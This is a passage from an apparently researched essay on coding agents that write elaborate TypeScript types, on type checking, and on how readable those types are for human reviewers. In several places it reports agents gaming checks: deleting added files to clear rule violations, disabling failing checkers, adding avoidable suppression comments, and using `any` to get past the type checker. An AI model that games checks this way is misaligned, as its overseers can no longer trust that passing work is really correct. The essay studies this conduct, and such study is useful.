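This is even easier to read, but the checker now accepts `"aeg"` too, and the program prints `undefined`.

Or the agent could build a more elaborate type:

```ts
type PrintableKeys<T> = {
  [K in keyof T]: T[K] extends string | number ? K : never
}[keyof T];

function printProperty<T>(obj: T, key: PrintableKeys<T>) {
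  console.log(obj[key]);
}
```

`PrintableKeys` keeps only the names of properties that hold text or a number. It would stop a programmer from printing a nested address, for example, but nobody asked for that restriction, and `console.log` can print a nested address. The type also has the same weakness as `Paths`. If someone makes `age` optional, its type becomes "number or undefined", which doesn't fit the condition, so the checker rejects `"age"`.

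All three versions pass `tsc`. In an informal trial of coding tools on five tasks, the blog BeyondIT gave GitHub Copilot a very similar problem, a function that sorts data by a named key. Copilot wrote `any` twice in the function's signature. The function worked and passed both the tests and `tsc`. One function in a small trial can't show how often agents do this.

### When a project bans `any`

Many projects forbid explicit `any`, often with a rule from typescript-eslint, a tool that flags undesirable patterns in TypeScript code. In `printProperty`, such a ban rules out the easiest fix but still allows both the modest constraint and the elaborate type. It also allows other ways around the type checker, such as type assertions, unless the project bans those too.

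An obvious replacement for `any` is `unknown`, a type that accepts every value but permits almost no operations until the code has tested what the value is. The typescript-eslint rule *no-explicit-any* has a setting that makes this replacement automatically, which its documentation warns is "likely to cause additional type errors". In `printProperty`, changing the type of `obj` to `unknown` would make the checker reject `obj[key]` again, and the agent would have to find another fix.

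A ban on `any` sometimes leads directly to a plain type. typescript-eslint's *Avoiding anys with Linting and TypeScript* gives the example of a function that prints a friend's name in capitals. The function declares the name as `any`, so the checker doesn't object when someone passes a whole record. The right type is `string`, which is safer than `any` and just as easy to read.

Some users put such bans into skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads when a task matches their description. The checklist in *any type elimination*, on skills.sh, forbids undocumented uses of `as any` and new suppression comments used as workarounds, but the skill recommends `unknown` for data from outside the program. Playbooks' *Type Safety Guardian* requires "zero tolerance" for both `any` and `unknown`. An agent that follows it can't use `unknown`, the safe type for a server's reply that the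 program hasn't checked yet, so it may well use a type assertion instead, which makes the code less safe.

No study appears to have banned `any` and examined the types that agents wrote instead. The closest evidence concerns a different kind of shortcut. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, gave agents 25 pull requests with planted violations of project rules, such as a new command without its required test. A commercial checker told the agents where each violation was. Agents sometimes got rid of a violation by deleting a file that the pull request had added. The checker could also object to such deletions, and Wynter ran the experiment with this feature on and off:

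| Model | Runs with deletions, feature off | Runs with deletions, feature on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 of 125 | 7 of 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 of 125 | 2 of 125 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17 of 125 | 0 of 125 |

With the feature on, deletions fell by 10 to 22 percentage points and real repairs rose by 8 to 21, so the agents seem to have replaced most of the deletions with repairs. A ban on `any` might likewise lead mostly to better code. But Wynter tested project rules instead of types, gave the agents no compiler, and didn't measure how complicated the repairs were. Wynter's company also sells the checker.

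In *AgenticTyper*, agents could suppress type errors but weren't allowed to change what the code did. They cleared all 633 type errors in two company projects, totalling 81,000 lines of JavaScript, in about 20 minutes. They left 409 suppression comments, of which the study classified 383 as necessary and 26 as avoidable. In some of the avoidable cases, an agent had silenced an error in several places instead of dealing with its single source. The agents therefore seldom used suppression comments when they had a better option, but they had instructions on when to use them.

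Without such instructions, agents may be less careful. In *AI has a clear vendetta against PyRight*, a programmer under the name determinedquokka wrote that every agent they had tried tended to turn off whatever was failing. They therefore told an agent not to change the settings of Pyright, a Python type checker, or add comments to ignore errors, and to skip any error it couldn't reasonably fix. An agent allowed to leave an error in place doesn't need an escape hatch or an elaborate type.

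A strict language doesn't have to encourage elaborate types. ArkTS, a language for writing apps for the HarmonyOS operating system, looks much like TypeScript but restricts `any`. TypeScript programmers often add a property to an existing object, whereas ArkTS requires a class that lists the properties in advance. *ArkEval* (2026) explains that models can therefore write plausible TypeScript that the ArkTS compiler rejects. The fix in this case is a plain type that takes a little longer to write.

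### Ronacher's tests and later evidence

The best-known complaint about strict checking is Ronacher's *In Support Of Shitty Types* (2025). In his tests, adding a type check to the agent's loop made agents perform worse. An agent would get the code running first and check the types only at the end. It would then find errors, sometimes try repeatedly to fix them without making progress, and use up much of its context, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. Checking after every edit used even more context.

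Complicated types made the problem worse. Ronacher gave agents the type definitions of TanStack Router, a library that handles navigation between pages of a web application. The agents guessed at what the types meant, sometimes badly. When they ran into type errors, they tried "all kinds of manipulations, none of which are helpful". They did better with Go, whose types are much simpler. Ronacher doesn't say that the agents wrote elaborate types, so his essay is better evidence that existing elaborate types can confuse agents than that checking makes agents write more of them.

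This was one programmer's experience with models from the summer of 2025. Six months later, in *A Language For Agents*, Ronacher (2026) wrote that he often chose JavaScript where he would once have used Python, because agents did much better with TypeScript. He still complained that TypeScript code can often run even though it fails the type check, which can mislead an agent about whether its work is finished. He also thought that agents had less trouble with generics than with macros (code that generates other code), because a generic mostly repeats one structure with different placeholders.

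In *Fast and Hard Code*, published in August, Ronacher (2026) observed that some of the friction that mattered for people doesn't matter for agents, and that more projects were choosing "hard languages" such as Rust. He doesn't return to TanStack Router or conditional types in either of his 2026 essays, so it isn't clear whether he still thinks agents can't read them.

A benchmark from 2025 also suggests that models of that time struggled to reason about types. TF-Bench, which He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, created, has 188 tasks from Haskell's standard library. The model sees the code of a function and the types of the functions it calls, and has to work out the function's own type. In a harder version, the researchers replaced every meaningful name, so that a model couldn't rely on familiar words. This simplified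 example is based on `break`, a function that splits a list in two:

```haskell
-- original names
not  :: Bool -> Bool
span :: (a -> Bool) -> [a] -> ([a], [a])
break p = span (not . p)

-- replaced names
f1 :: T1 -> T1
f2 :: (t1 -> T1) -> [t1] -> ([t1], [t1])
f3 p = f2 (f1 . p)

-- answer: f3 :: (t1 -> T1) -> [t1] -> ([t1], [t1])
```

The dot means that `f1` receives the result of `p`, so `p` must return a `T1`. The combined function goes to `f2`, which requires a function that takes a `t1`, so `p` must take a `t1`. The rest of the answer comes from the type of `f2`.

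The best of 64 models on the harder version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered 55.85% of the tasks correctly. This figure is only of historical interest because newer models are much more capable, though nobody appears to have published scores for them. The tasks also include no types that compute other types, and a coding agent can get a type from the compiler instead of working it out. Better reasoning could make code more readable by helping an agent find the modest constraint, or less readable by letting it finish an elaborate type that a weaker model would have abandoned in favour of `any`.

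Later evidence on checking in the loop is more favourable than Ronacher's. The team behind Pyrefly, Meta's type checker for Python, tested it with a simple agent of its own. The *PyCon US 2026 Typing Summit Recap* reports that on well-typed code from inside Meta, type checking raised the success rate from 79.6% to 83.9% and cut the number of steps by 21%. The team used a different checker, Pyre, for that code. Type checking made no measurable difference on lightly typed code. The figures don't describe the types the agents wrote, and Python doesn't yet have an equivalent of TypeScript's conditional and mapped types, though PEP 827, a proposal presented at the same meeting, would add something similar.

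Some language designers expect strict types to help agents. Matsakis (2026), in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, argues that Rust's types keep agents on track where tests aren't enough. He often finds that an agent's code passes his first few tests and then fails the next one in a way he couldn't have imagined. But he says a type system can't show that a program does what its author wanted. He also admits that having spent much of his career designing Rust inclines him to think it suits agents.

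### How often agents run the checker

Type checking can help or harm an agent only if the agent runs the checker. In *Type errors cost our coding agents under 1% of their time*, Nazarova (2026) examined public benchmarks of real software problems in ten languages. Nazarova runs Evil Martians, a consultancy that built the official coding-agent benchmark for the web framework Ruby on Rails. The company added its own runs and published all of them, along with the scripts.

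Agents ran `tsc` in only about one in ten TypeScript runs. Even after the company installed a plugin that gives Claude Code access to type information, the agents made their edits without using it. Type errors accounted for less than 1% of the time of the company's own agents. One agent spent 13 minutes on a single browser check, longer than agents spent on all the Ruby type errors in twelve Rails runs.

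If an agent never runs the checker, type errors can't push it towards elaborate types, so these results count against the strict-checking explanation for agents left to themselves. However, the time figure seems to come from runs in Ruby and Rust, not TypeScript, and the count of `tsc` runs may miss checks that ran as part of a project's build command. The benchmarks also consist of problems in existing projects, which probably call for fewer new types than building a feature does.

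Agents do check types when told to. The company ran agents 104 times on one Rails application, in plain Ruby and in versions with two type systems for Ruby, Sorbet and RBS. When the agents had types and instructions to check them, they spent 20% to 28% of their time on the type tools. They solved 57% to 61% of the tasks, compared with 58% in plain Ruby, so the checking didn't clearly improve their results. But Nazarova didn't measure how readable the types were, and neither Sorbet nor RBS has anything like a conditional type, so the experiment can't show what an agent does in a strict TypeScript project.

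Some tools check an agent's code whether or not the agent chooses to run a check. Kiro's *Are AI coding agents actually getting better?* describes a code editor that runs diagnostics after an agent edits files, using whichever checkers the user has installed, such as `tsc`. Many projects also require a pull request to pass a type check before it can be merged. Strict checking could still push agents towards elaborate types in those settings.

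Du, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Trellis*, recorded how agents using three open models repaired compiler errors on tasks in C, C++ and TypeScript. Depending on the model, 24% to 37% of the attempts that produced a patch introduced at least one compiler error, and 30% to 74% of the attempts that introduced errors still had errors at the end. In some cases the agent had never compiled the broken file.

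More than half of the agents' successful repairs changed only one to five lines. This suggests that agents were mostly correcting names or adding short annotations, not building new types. But small changes don't rule out elaborate types, since `DeepUnwrap` fits on one line. Du and colleagues also combined C and C++ with TypeScript, so their figures may be weak evidence about types in particular.

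### Other explanations

Agents may write elaborate types because they learned from code that contains them. TanStack describes how its developers tried to make TypeScript work out the valid options for each AI model. They first wrote more than ten overloads, but the checker sometimes picked the wrong one and offered video options for an image. They then had TypeScript infer everything. This worked, but it took 50 to 100 lines of type code for text, images and audio alone, and the developers found it "almost impossible to reason about". They were trying to give users accurate types, not to satisfy a rule against `any`.

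A model that has seen many libraries of this kind might write similar types for an ordinary web page. But most types in public code are simple, so a model that copied the most common style would write simple types. Imitation explains elaborate types only if agents copy the style of libraries when writing ordinary applications that don't need it.

Users can also ask for elaborate types, sometimes without realising it. Playbooks' *TypeScript Advanced Types* skill covers conditional types, mapped types and a recursive type for dotted paths. An agent is supposed to load it for complex type logic, but also for "ensuring compile-time type safety", which could describe almost any TypeScript task. Tessl's *typescript-magician* skill is meant for designing complex generic types, replacing `any` and resolving compiler errors. With it installed, an agent that only has to fix one error may also receive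 instructions on complex generics. In the prompt *TypeScript Type Expert Agent Role*, wkaandemir (2026) explicitly asks for type-level programming.

The Playbooks skill recommends avoiding type assertions and warns against overusing `any`, but its examples of an API client and a builder both contain `as any`. The API client would also fail type checking, because its type requires every web address to support four kinds of request and neither address in the example supports all four. The skill recommends simple types where possible, but lists this under performance. An agent that imitated the examples would produce both elaborate types and assertions that bypass type checking. It is unknown how many people use these skills, so they are evidence only that some agents receive such instructions.

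Another possibility is that programmers used to avoid elaborate types because they took too much effort to write. Willison (2026), a co-creator of the Python web framework Django, had long resisted type hints because they slowed him down, but finds them much more attractive now that an agent can write them. He was writing about types in general, but the same reasoning could apply to elaborate ones. A programmer who wouldn't spend an hour writing a recursive type may accept one that an agent wrote in a minute.

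Training could also contribute, if AI companies reward models for code that compiles. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) found that 94% of the compile errors in TypeScript from several small models were type errors, so a reward for compiling would mostly reward satisfying the type checker. But `any` satisfies it as well as an elaborate type does, and with less work. Unless the reward also penalised escape hatches such as `any`, it would probably teach a model to use more of them.

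Mündler and colleagues also tested a very strict form of checking. As a model wrote a program, their system blocked any continuation that couldn't lead to correctly typed code. In one example, a model was about to pass a number to `parseInt`, a function that expects text. The system blocked this, and the model added `.toString()` to convert the number. The model had little opportunity for anything more elaborate, because the exercises were short and the system covered only part of TypeScript.

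These explanations predict different results. If strict checking is the cause, the same agent should write more elaborate types for the same task when its code has to pass `tsc`, and still more elaborate ones when it also can't use `any`. If the agent is imitating libraries, turning off the checker should make little difference. If a skill is responsible, removing the skill file should be enough to make the types simpler.

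In the pull requests that Lee and colleagues studied, agents used more kinds of advanced type feature than people did, and also added `any` more often. This doesn't fit well with the idea that agents write elaborate types because they can't use `any`, although the average could combine strict projects with lenient ones. It fits better with agents having picked up both habits from the code and instructions they were given.

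## When a stronger type stops helping a reviewer

Whatever leads an agent to write an elaborate type, the person reviewing the pull request has to decide whether to accept it. A type helps that person if it meets four conditions:

1. It takes less effort to read than the code it spares them.
2. The checker verifies the code against it.
3. The reviewer can tell that it matches what the program is meant to do.
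4. When a later change causes a type error, a programmer can trace the error to its cause.

Nobody has tested these conditions in an experiment with code reviewers, so the support for them comes from worked examples and from the related field of machine-checked proof. A type that fails one of the conditions may still catch mistakes, and a team may want it for that reason alone, but the reviewer will have at least as much to read as before.

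### Reading time and number of uses

A type saves reading when it lets someone skip code. A reviewer who knows that `find("user")` returns a `User` doesn't have to open `find` to check, but they have to understand its type first.

Suppose a type takes ten minutes to read and then saves 20 seconds at each use. These are invented numbers, but they show how the balance works:

```text
10 minutes = 600 seconds
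600 seconds / 20 seconds per use = 30 uses
```

The type saves time overall only after 30 uses. A programmer who comes across it 200 times a year in a shared library spends ten minutes understanding it and saves 67 minutes. If an agent wrote the type for a single application page that uses it twice, the reviewer saves only 40 seconds, for a net loss of more than nine minutes.

The figure of 30 uses applies to each person who studies the type. If ten colleagues all study it, each needs 30 uses to make the effort worthwhile, but if one studies it and the others rely on that person's understanding, 30 uses among all ten are enough. Popular libraries work roughly this way, with a few maintainers who understand the types and many users who rely on them. An agent's new type has no such maintainers yet, so the reviewer is the first person to read it, and may be the only one if the type is used in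 just one part of an application.

Preventing mistakes also saves time. Suppose that, without the type, one use in 100 would contain a mistake that takes an hour to find. Preventing those mistakes saves another 36 seconds per use on average, so the type makes up for the time spent on it after 11 uses instead of 30. A type with only two uses would do so only if about one use in 13 would otherwise contain such a mistake. Some mistakes take up far more than an hour, and a type that prevents those needs fewer uses.

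The best objection to this calculation is that most people, like Waterluvian with dotted paths, never read the type. That is usually true of a library's users, whose reading time is close to zero. But a reviewer must read the definition before approving it, and even users may need time to learn that they can ignore the type. In an August interview with Software Engineering Daily (2026), Daniel Rosenwasser, TypeScript's product manager, said of new language features that people "have to know whether or not they have to know about it".

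Practice shortens the ten minutes. O'Reilly's *Generics and Type-Level Programming*, a chapter of the book *Effective TypeScript*, recommends a collection of hundreds of type-system puzzles. It also warns that TypeScript's language for types isn't especially intuitive or pleasant to use. A team that relies on such practice needs every reviewer to have done it, not just the enthusiasts.

### One function in four versions

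A type can spare a reviewer the code only if the checker has compared the two. In TypeScript this depends on how the programmer writes the type, even when callers see no difference. Take a function that returns a user or an order, depending on its argument:

```ts
type User = { name: string };
type Order = { total: number };

const ada: User = { name: "Ada" };
const lastOrder: Order = { total: 40 };
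```

It should return `ada` for "user" and `lastOrder` for "order". Every version below returns them the wrong way round, to show whether the checker notices. The simplest return type is a plain union:

```ts
function find(kind: "user" | "order"): User | Order {
  if (kind === "user") return lastOrder;  // swapped, no error
  return ada;
}
```

The checker accepts this because each result is a user or an order, and the return type requires nothing more. But callers can't go far wrong. The checker rejects `find("user").name` until the caller has tested which of the two came back. That test is a nuisance when the caller already knows the answer, and programmers often use more precise types to avoid it. Overloads are one way:

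```ts
function find(kind: "user"): User;
function find(kind: "order"): Order;
function find(kind: "user" | "order"): User | Order {
  if (kind === "user") return lastOrder;  // swapped, no error
  return ada;
}
```

In TypeScript, overloads are extra signatures above a single body. Callers see only the first two signatures, so `find("user")` now has the type `User`. The checker compares the body with the third signature, which has the same union as before, and misses the swap again. The caller now has no protection, so `find("user").name.toUpperCase()` passes the type check and crashes. Scala's overloads for `map` avoid this weakness because each has its own body. In TypeScript, a caller whose variable could hold either word also can't use these two overloads until someone adds another for that case.

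A lookup type takes the result from a table of types:

```ts
type Results = { user: User; order: Order };

function find<K extends keyof Results>(kind: K): Results[K] {
  if (kind === "user") return lastOrder as Results[K];  // swapped, no error
  return ada as Results[K];
}
```

`K` is the type of the argument, and `Results[K]` is the matching entry in the table. Without the two assertions (`as Results[K]`), the checker would reject both this body and the correct one. It doesn't use the test of `kind` to determine `K`, so it requires a value that fits both entries, an object that is both a user and an order. The assertions remove the error, and nothing else would have warned anyone about the swap.

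A conditional return type has the same problem:

```ts
type Result<K> = K extends "user" ? User : Order;

function find<K extends "user" | "order">(kind: K): Result<K> {
  if (kind === "user") return lastOrder as Result<K>;  // swapped, no error
  return ada as Result<K>;
}
```

With the lookup type, a programmer can avoid the assertions by building the function around a table of values that matches the table of types:

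```ts
function find<K extends keyof Results>(kind: K): Results[K] {
  const found: Results = { user: lastOrder, order: ada };  // two errors
  return found[kind];
}
```

Now the checker compares each value with its entry in `Results` and reports both mistakes. If preparing every value in advance would be slow, the table can hold functions that fetch the values.

| Return type | Type that `find("user")` gives the caller | Needs an assertion | Checker catches the swap |
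|---|---|---|---|
| Plain union | `User` or `Order` | No | No |
| Overloads | `User` | No | No |
| Lookup type, with `if` | `User` | Yes | No |
| Lookup type, with a table of values | `User` | No | Yes |
| Conditional type | `User` | Yes | No |

Microsoft has tried to fix the two versions that need assertions. *Announcing TypeScript 5.8 Beta* (2025) introduced a check that determines which result the return type requires in each branch of an `if`. It would have caught the swap. But the check worked only if any conditional type listed every alternative and ended in `never`, and if the value that decides the result was its own parameter rather than a property of an options object. The announcement also encouraged programmers to keep their functions' types simple where possible.

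A month later, Microsoft withdrew the check in *Announcing TypeScript 5.8* (2025) and said it hoped to ship it in version 5.9. In its July 2026 announcement of version 7.0, Microsoft doesn't mention the check and promises the same type checking as in version 6.0, so both versions of the code apparently still need their assertions. Releasebot lists stronger checks for "distributive types", the conditional types that split unions, among the additions in the 7.1 beta. These checks could change the result for the conditional version.

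A one-line test that calls `find("user")` and checks for the name "Ada" would expose the swap as soon as it ran. A short function with an assertion and a good test may well be safer than a long one without either. But the reviewer is then relying on the test and has to read it. They also have to open the body to find the assertion, because the signature doesn't show it, as in Michel's function.

A plain type can fail this condition too. Microsoft's final TypeScript 5.8 announcement describes a function that should return a `URL` object, either from a cache or newly created. The programmer forgot to create the object and returned the address as a string instead. The cache had the type `any`, so the checker combined `any` and `string` into `any`, which fits everything, and accepted the mistake. Version 5.8 checks the two alternatives separately, but only when they appear directly in a `return`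 statement. If the programmer first stores the result in a variable without a declared type, the mistake still passes.

### Proofs and intentions

When the checker verifies the code against its type, a reviewer may see no reason to read the type, because `tsc` would have reported any mismatch.

But the checker can't detect when a type fails to express what was wanted, because it only compares the code with the type. If the dotted-path type allows "user", for example, the checker will accept it even in a function meant to fill in a single field. The problem is worse when one agent writes both the type and the code, because the same misunderstanding of the task may end up in both.

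Machine-checked proofs are the extreme case. In languages such as Lean and Rocq, a mathematical statement is a type and a proof of the statement is a program that has that type, so checking the proof means type-checking the program. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, wrote that he would much rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He argued that it doesn't matter if the AI makes things up, because the proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

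For some statements, reading only the type works extremely well. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete proof of the theorem in Lean in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. A reader who confirms that the Lean statement means the same thing, and who trusts Lean, can ignore the rest.

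Statements about software are harder to judge. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), which would take a person almost six years to read at one line a second, day and night. Rocq checks the proofs, so people can concentrate on the statements.

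EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about 239 fuzz tests, which are programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Each proof establishes that the program would finish normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (here, a condition that the test itself checks). This is a far stronger guarantee than running the test, which tries only some inputs, but far weaker than a proof that the library works. For example, an image library that turned every picture black could still meet the guarantee if the test never checked the colours.

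OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how the libraries' existing fuzz tests were automatically converted into the statements, so Claude didn't have to invent them. This makes the statements easier to trust, because the people who wrote the tests understood their purpose. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, conforms to its published standard. That comes closer to showing that the code works, but someone then has to check the formal version of the standard against the published one.

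Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the definitions behind a proof need outside review, but the proof itself doesn't. Because Claude's proofs are about compiled programs, readers have to trust a description of the processor and of how Linux runs a program, but not a compiler or a formal description of each programming language. Keles wants people to name the proved properties instead of calling software "formally verified".

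A proof checker will also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from a test of AI tools that translate mathematics into Lean. The tool received a deliberately false claim: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The tool wrote:

```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
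```

The symbol `ℕ` restricts `x` to the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and none of them is 5, so the assumption `h` can never hold. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim.

In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's Lean versions of graduate-level statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals. In a separate case, researchers asked Claude to model how Etcd, a database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude produced essentially the model from a well-known paper on the method. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company, so they have an interest in concluding that verification takes expertise, but their examples are easy to follow without that expertise.

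A reader can spot the mistake in `step` because the theorem fits on one line and one symbol is wrong. If the theorem took ten minutes to understand, many readers would trust the green tick instead. Readable statements therefore matter more as checking gets stronger, because the statement is the main thing left for a person to review.

Some intentions are never stated. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) deals with bugs that break a program's implicit rules and seldom trigger automated tools. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. Language models therefore give teams another way to look for such bugs, without first writing a type for every rule.

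### Tracing a later error

Suppose a programmer adds a third kind of result, an invoice with a `total` and a `dueDate`, to a correct version of `find`. In the version with a table of values, they add `invoice: Invoice` to `Results`. The checker immediately reports that `found` lacks the property `invoice`, and the error points to the line where the programmer has to add it.

With the conditional type, they add "invoice" to the words that `find` accepts:

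```ts
type Result<K> = K extends "user" ? User : Order;

type A = Result<"invoice">;  // result: Order
```

`Result` sends anything other than "user" to its second branch, so the checker treats an invoice as an order and reports nothing. Later a colleague writes `find("invoice").dueDate` and gets an error that `dueDate` doesn't exist on type `Order`, although they never asked for an order. To find the cause, they have to open `find`, then `Result`, and work out the condition. If they use only `total`, which orders also have, they get no error, and the program displays the last order's total as the invoice's total.

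Microsoft's TypeScript 5.8 beta announcement compares two error messages, using a function that shows the user a menu and returns either one string or a list of strings, depending on an argument. Without the new check, a programmer who returns a list gets "Type 'string[]' is not assignable to type 'QuickPickReturn<S>'" and has to look up `QuickPickReturn` and evaluate it. The same message appears when the code is correct, so it doesn't show that there is a mistake. With the new check, a programmer who returns the list in the wrong branch gets "Type 'string[]' is not assignable to type 'string'", which names two plain types, so there is nothing to look up or evaluate.

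Defenders of elaborate types can answer, often correctly, that a confusing error is better than a late one. The swapped user and order give no error, and the mistake shows only when a program prints the wrong thing, possibly in front of a customer. But some runtime errors are clear. If a looser library had let the faulty Diesel query through, the PostgreSQL database would have rejected it with the message that the query has no "FROM-clause entry" for the table `posts`. That message is much clearer than the compiler's error about `Once` and `Never`, though it appears only when someone runs the query.

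Bad error messages also come partly from the tools. Argus helped programmers locate far more trait faults without any change to the types, so types that fail this condition today might meet it with a better editor.

### Explanations from an AI

A reviewer can now ask an AI what a type means. If an explanation cuts the ten minutes to one, the invented type makes up for its reading time after three uses instead of 30. However, the AI can also explain the code that the type spares people from reading. If that cuts the saving at each use from 20 seconds to two, the type needs 30 uses again. Explanations strengthen the case for an elaborate type only if they cut the time needed to understand it by a larger proportion than they cut the saving at each use.

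The reviewer also has to trust the explanation, and no checker compares it with the type. Tolmach and Klaus mention a study of specifications that language models wrote for Verus, a tool for proving facts about Rust programs. Some of the specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong results or rejected correct ones. Other language models that judged the specifications missed a quarter of these failures. Stronger models will miss fewer, but an agent that misunderstood the task when it wrote a type can easily repeat the misunderstanding when it explains the type.

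Examples are safer than prose because the type checker can test them. If an AI explains that `Paths<Account>` covers only single fields, the reviewer can ask for a line that assigns "user" to a variable of that type. The line should fail if the explanation is right, but `tsc` accepts it.

The PyTorch contributor ezyang describes a simpler remedy in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*. When a model proposes a fix that seems hard to understand, ezyang tells it to try a different way, and repeats this until the change is obviously correct. An agent can write another draft in minutes, so a reviewer who doesn't understand a new type can ask for a plainer one instead of an explanation. ezyang also thinks that review within a team is mainly for getting people to agree about how the system should work. Unlike a private explanation to one reviewer, a plain type is there for everyone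 who opens the file later.

That remedy works for types the agent has just written. A reviewer can't get a plainer version of a library like servant or TanStack Form during a review, so an explanation of its types may be the best help available.

### AIs as the main readers

A more radical reply is that most code will soon have only AI readers, so it won't matter what people find hard to read. Rosenwasser accepted part of this. A stricter checker catches more bugs but also rejects more correct code, so programmers have to write extra types to get that code accepted. He wondered whether this trade-off changes now that models can write the extra types. He also suggested that models could write checks for a particular team's habits, which few people have had time to write.

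But he added that in all his discussions with other language designers, their concerns about complexity and familiarity seemed to apply equally to models. Ronacher's 2025 tests with Go also suggested this, but current models are far more capable and may soon read `FieldMeta` without difficulty.

Even then, only the effort of reading would fall. An AI reviewer that trusts the signature of `find` without opening the body will miss the swapped results just as a person would. It also can't learn what the program is meant to do from a type that expresses something else. And as long as a person has to approve the change, they need a description of it they can understand, whether that is a type, a test or a sentence in English.

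### Strong types that are worth the effort

People are not very good at finding bugs by reading, as the low scores in Flint and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment suggest. A type checker checks every use of a type each time it runs, including uses an agent adds next year, when nobody remembers why the type is there. A team can therefore reasonably accept a type that most of its reviewers can't follow, if the checker verifies the code against it and the mistakes it prevents are serious. Those reviewers then have to trust someone else's judgment that the type is right, as Mercury's engineers rely on the specialists who maintain its transaction libraries.

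Strong types help reviewers most when a short, stable statement replaces a lot of code. SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure Linux, is a good candidate. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a project in which people review the formal versions of the cryptographic standards and the main properties to prove. Agents write the proofs and the intermediate properties, and conventional programs, with no AI in them, compile the code and check the proofs. The formal standards take expertise to read, but many products benefit from them, and reviewers can compare them with a published document. By contrast, when an agent adds a recursive type to a single web form, the reviewer usually has only the task description to compare it with, and the type may never be used anywhere else.

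## Ways to keep types in generated code readable

A team that doesn't want recursive types in its web forms can set automatic limits, replace computed types with something plainer, or ask for examples that show what a type does. Most of the support for these remedies comes from reasoning and programmers' experience rather than measurement.

### Clippy's complexity score

Clippy, Rust's standard linter, flags code that compiles but could be better. Its `type_complexity` rule scores each type and warns when the score exceeds a limit, normally 250. The rule exists because overly complex types make code less readable, according to its documentation, which Klocwork's *RS.CLIPPY.TYPE_COMPLEXITY* reproduces.

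Rust's source code for the rule shows how the scoring works. A named type, tuple or array costs 10 points multiplied by its nesting level, which starts at 1 and rises by one inside each of these types. A function type costs 50 points per level, and a reference costs a single point. In the examples below, `Vec` is a list, `Box` is a pointer to a value stored elsewhere in memory, and `u32` is a whole number:

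```text
Vec<String>
  Vec           level 1    10
  String        level 2    20
  total                    30

Vec<Vec<Box<(u32, u32, u32, u32)>>>
  Vec           level 1    10
  Vec           level 2    20
  Box           level 3    30
  the tuple     level 4    40
  four u32s     level 5   200
  total                   300
```

The second type gets a warning. With three numbers in the tuple instead of four, it would score exactly 250 and pass.

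The second type is awkward, but a reader can understand it from the outside in without computing anything. The score measures how deeply a type nests, so it can miss types that the compiler has to work out. For instance, `I::Item` is the type of item that the iterator `I` produces. A reader may have to find the code for `I` to know what that type is, but `I::Item` scores only 30, the same as `Vec<String>`. The rule also doesn't count the conditions on a function's type parameters, where Diesel puts the requirements that led to `Once` and `Never`. A Haskell tool on Hackage, the language's package archive, also measures the nesting of a type signature, and it counts an addition such as `n + m` as one level, the same as a list.

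The limit of 250 is at least ten years old. It was already in the code of *clippy 0.0.32* on Docs.rs, with the same reason and no reference to a test on readers. Linebender, which develops the Rust user-interface library Xilem, found that the limit produced warnings for "rather simple types", such as a stored function with two arguments. Linebender raised the limit to 400 in Xilem's settings and described the new number as a guess.

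Clippy's maintainers no longer trust a related score, which rates the complexity of whole functions. Rust's documentation for that rule now begins, "We used to think it measured how hard a method is to understand." The maintainers leave the rule off by default so that nobody mistakes it for a measurement. The type score is still on by default, though no better evidence supports it. It's more useful as a prompt to look at a type again than as proof that the type is unreadable.

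### A rule against unnecessary type parameters

A narrower rule can be more reliable. typescript-eslint's *no-unnecessary-type-parameters* reports any type parameter that appears only once in the signature of a function, method or class. The purpose of a type parameter is to connect two types, such as an argument and a result, so one that appears only once connects nothing. The rule's documentation includes a longer version of the `printProperty` function from earlier:

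```ts
// before
function printProperty<T, K extends keyof T>(obj: T, key: K) {
  console.log(obj[key]);
}

// after
function printProperty<T>(obj: T, key: keyof T) {
  console.log(obj[key]);
}
```

Both versions reject a misspelt property name, but the second has one fewer placeholder. If the function returned `obj[key]` instead of printing it, the rule would allow `K`, because `K` would connect the property name to the type of the result.

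An unnecessary type parameter can also hide a type assertion. The signature `parseJSON<T>(input: string): T` lets a caller write `parseJSON<Person>(text)` and get a value typed as `Person`, although nothing has checked that the text describes one. The rule reports `T`, and the suggested replacement returns `unknown`, so the caller has to check the value before using it.

The documentation gives no measurement of how much this helps readers, but the benefit in `printProperty` is easy to see. However, the rule does little about elaborate types. It counts how often each parameter appears, not how many parameters there are, and it doesn't cover standalone type definitions, so `FieldMeta` and `DeepUnwrap` would both pass.

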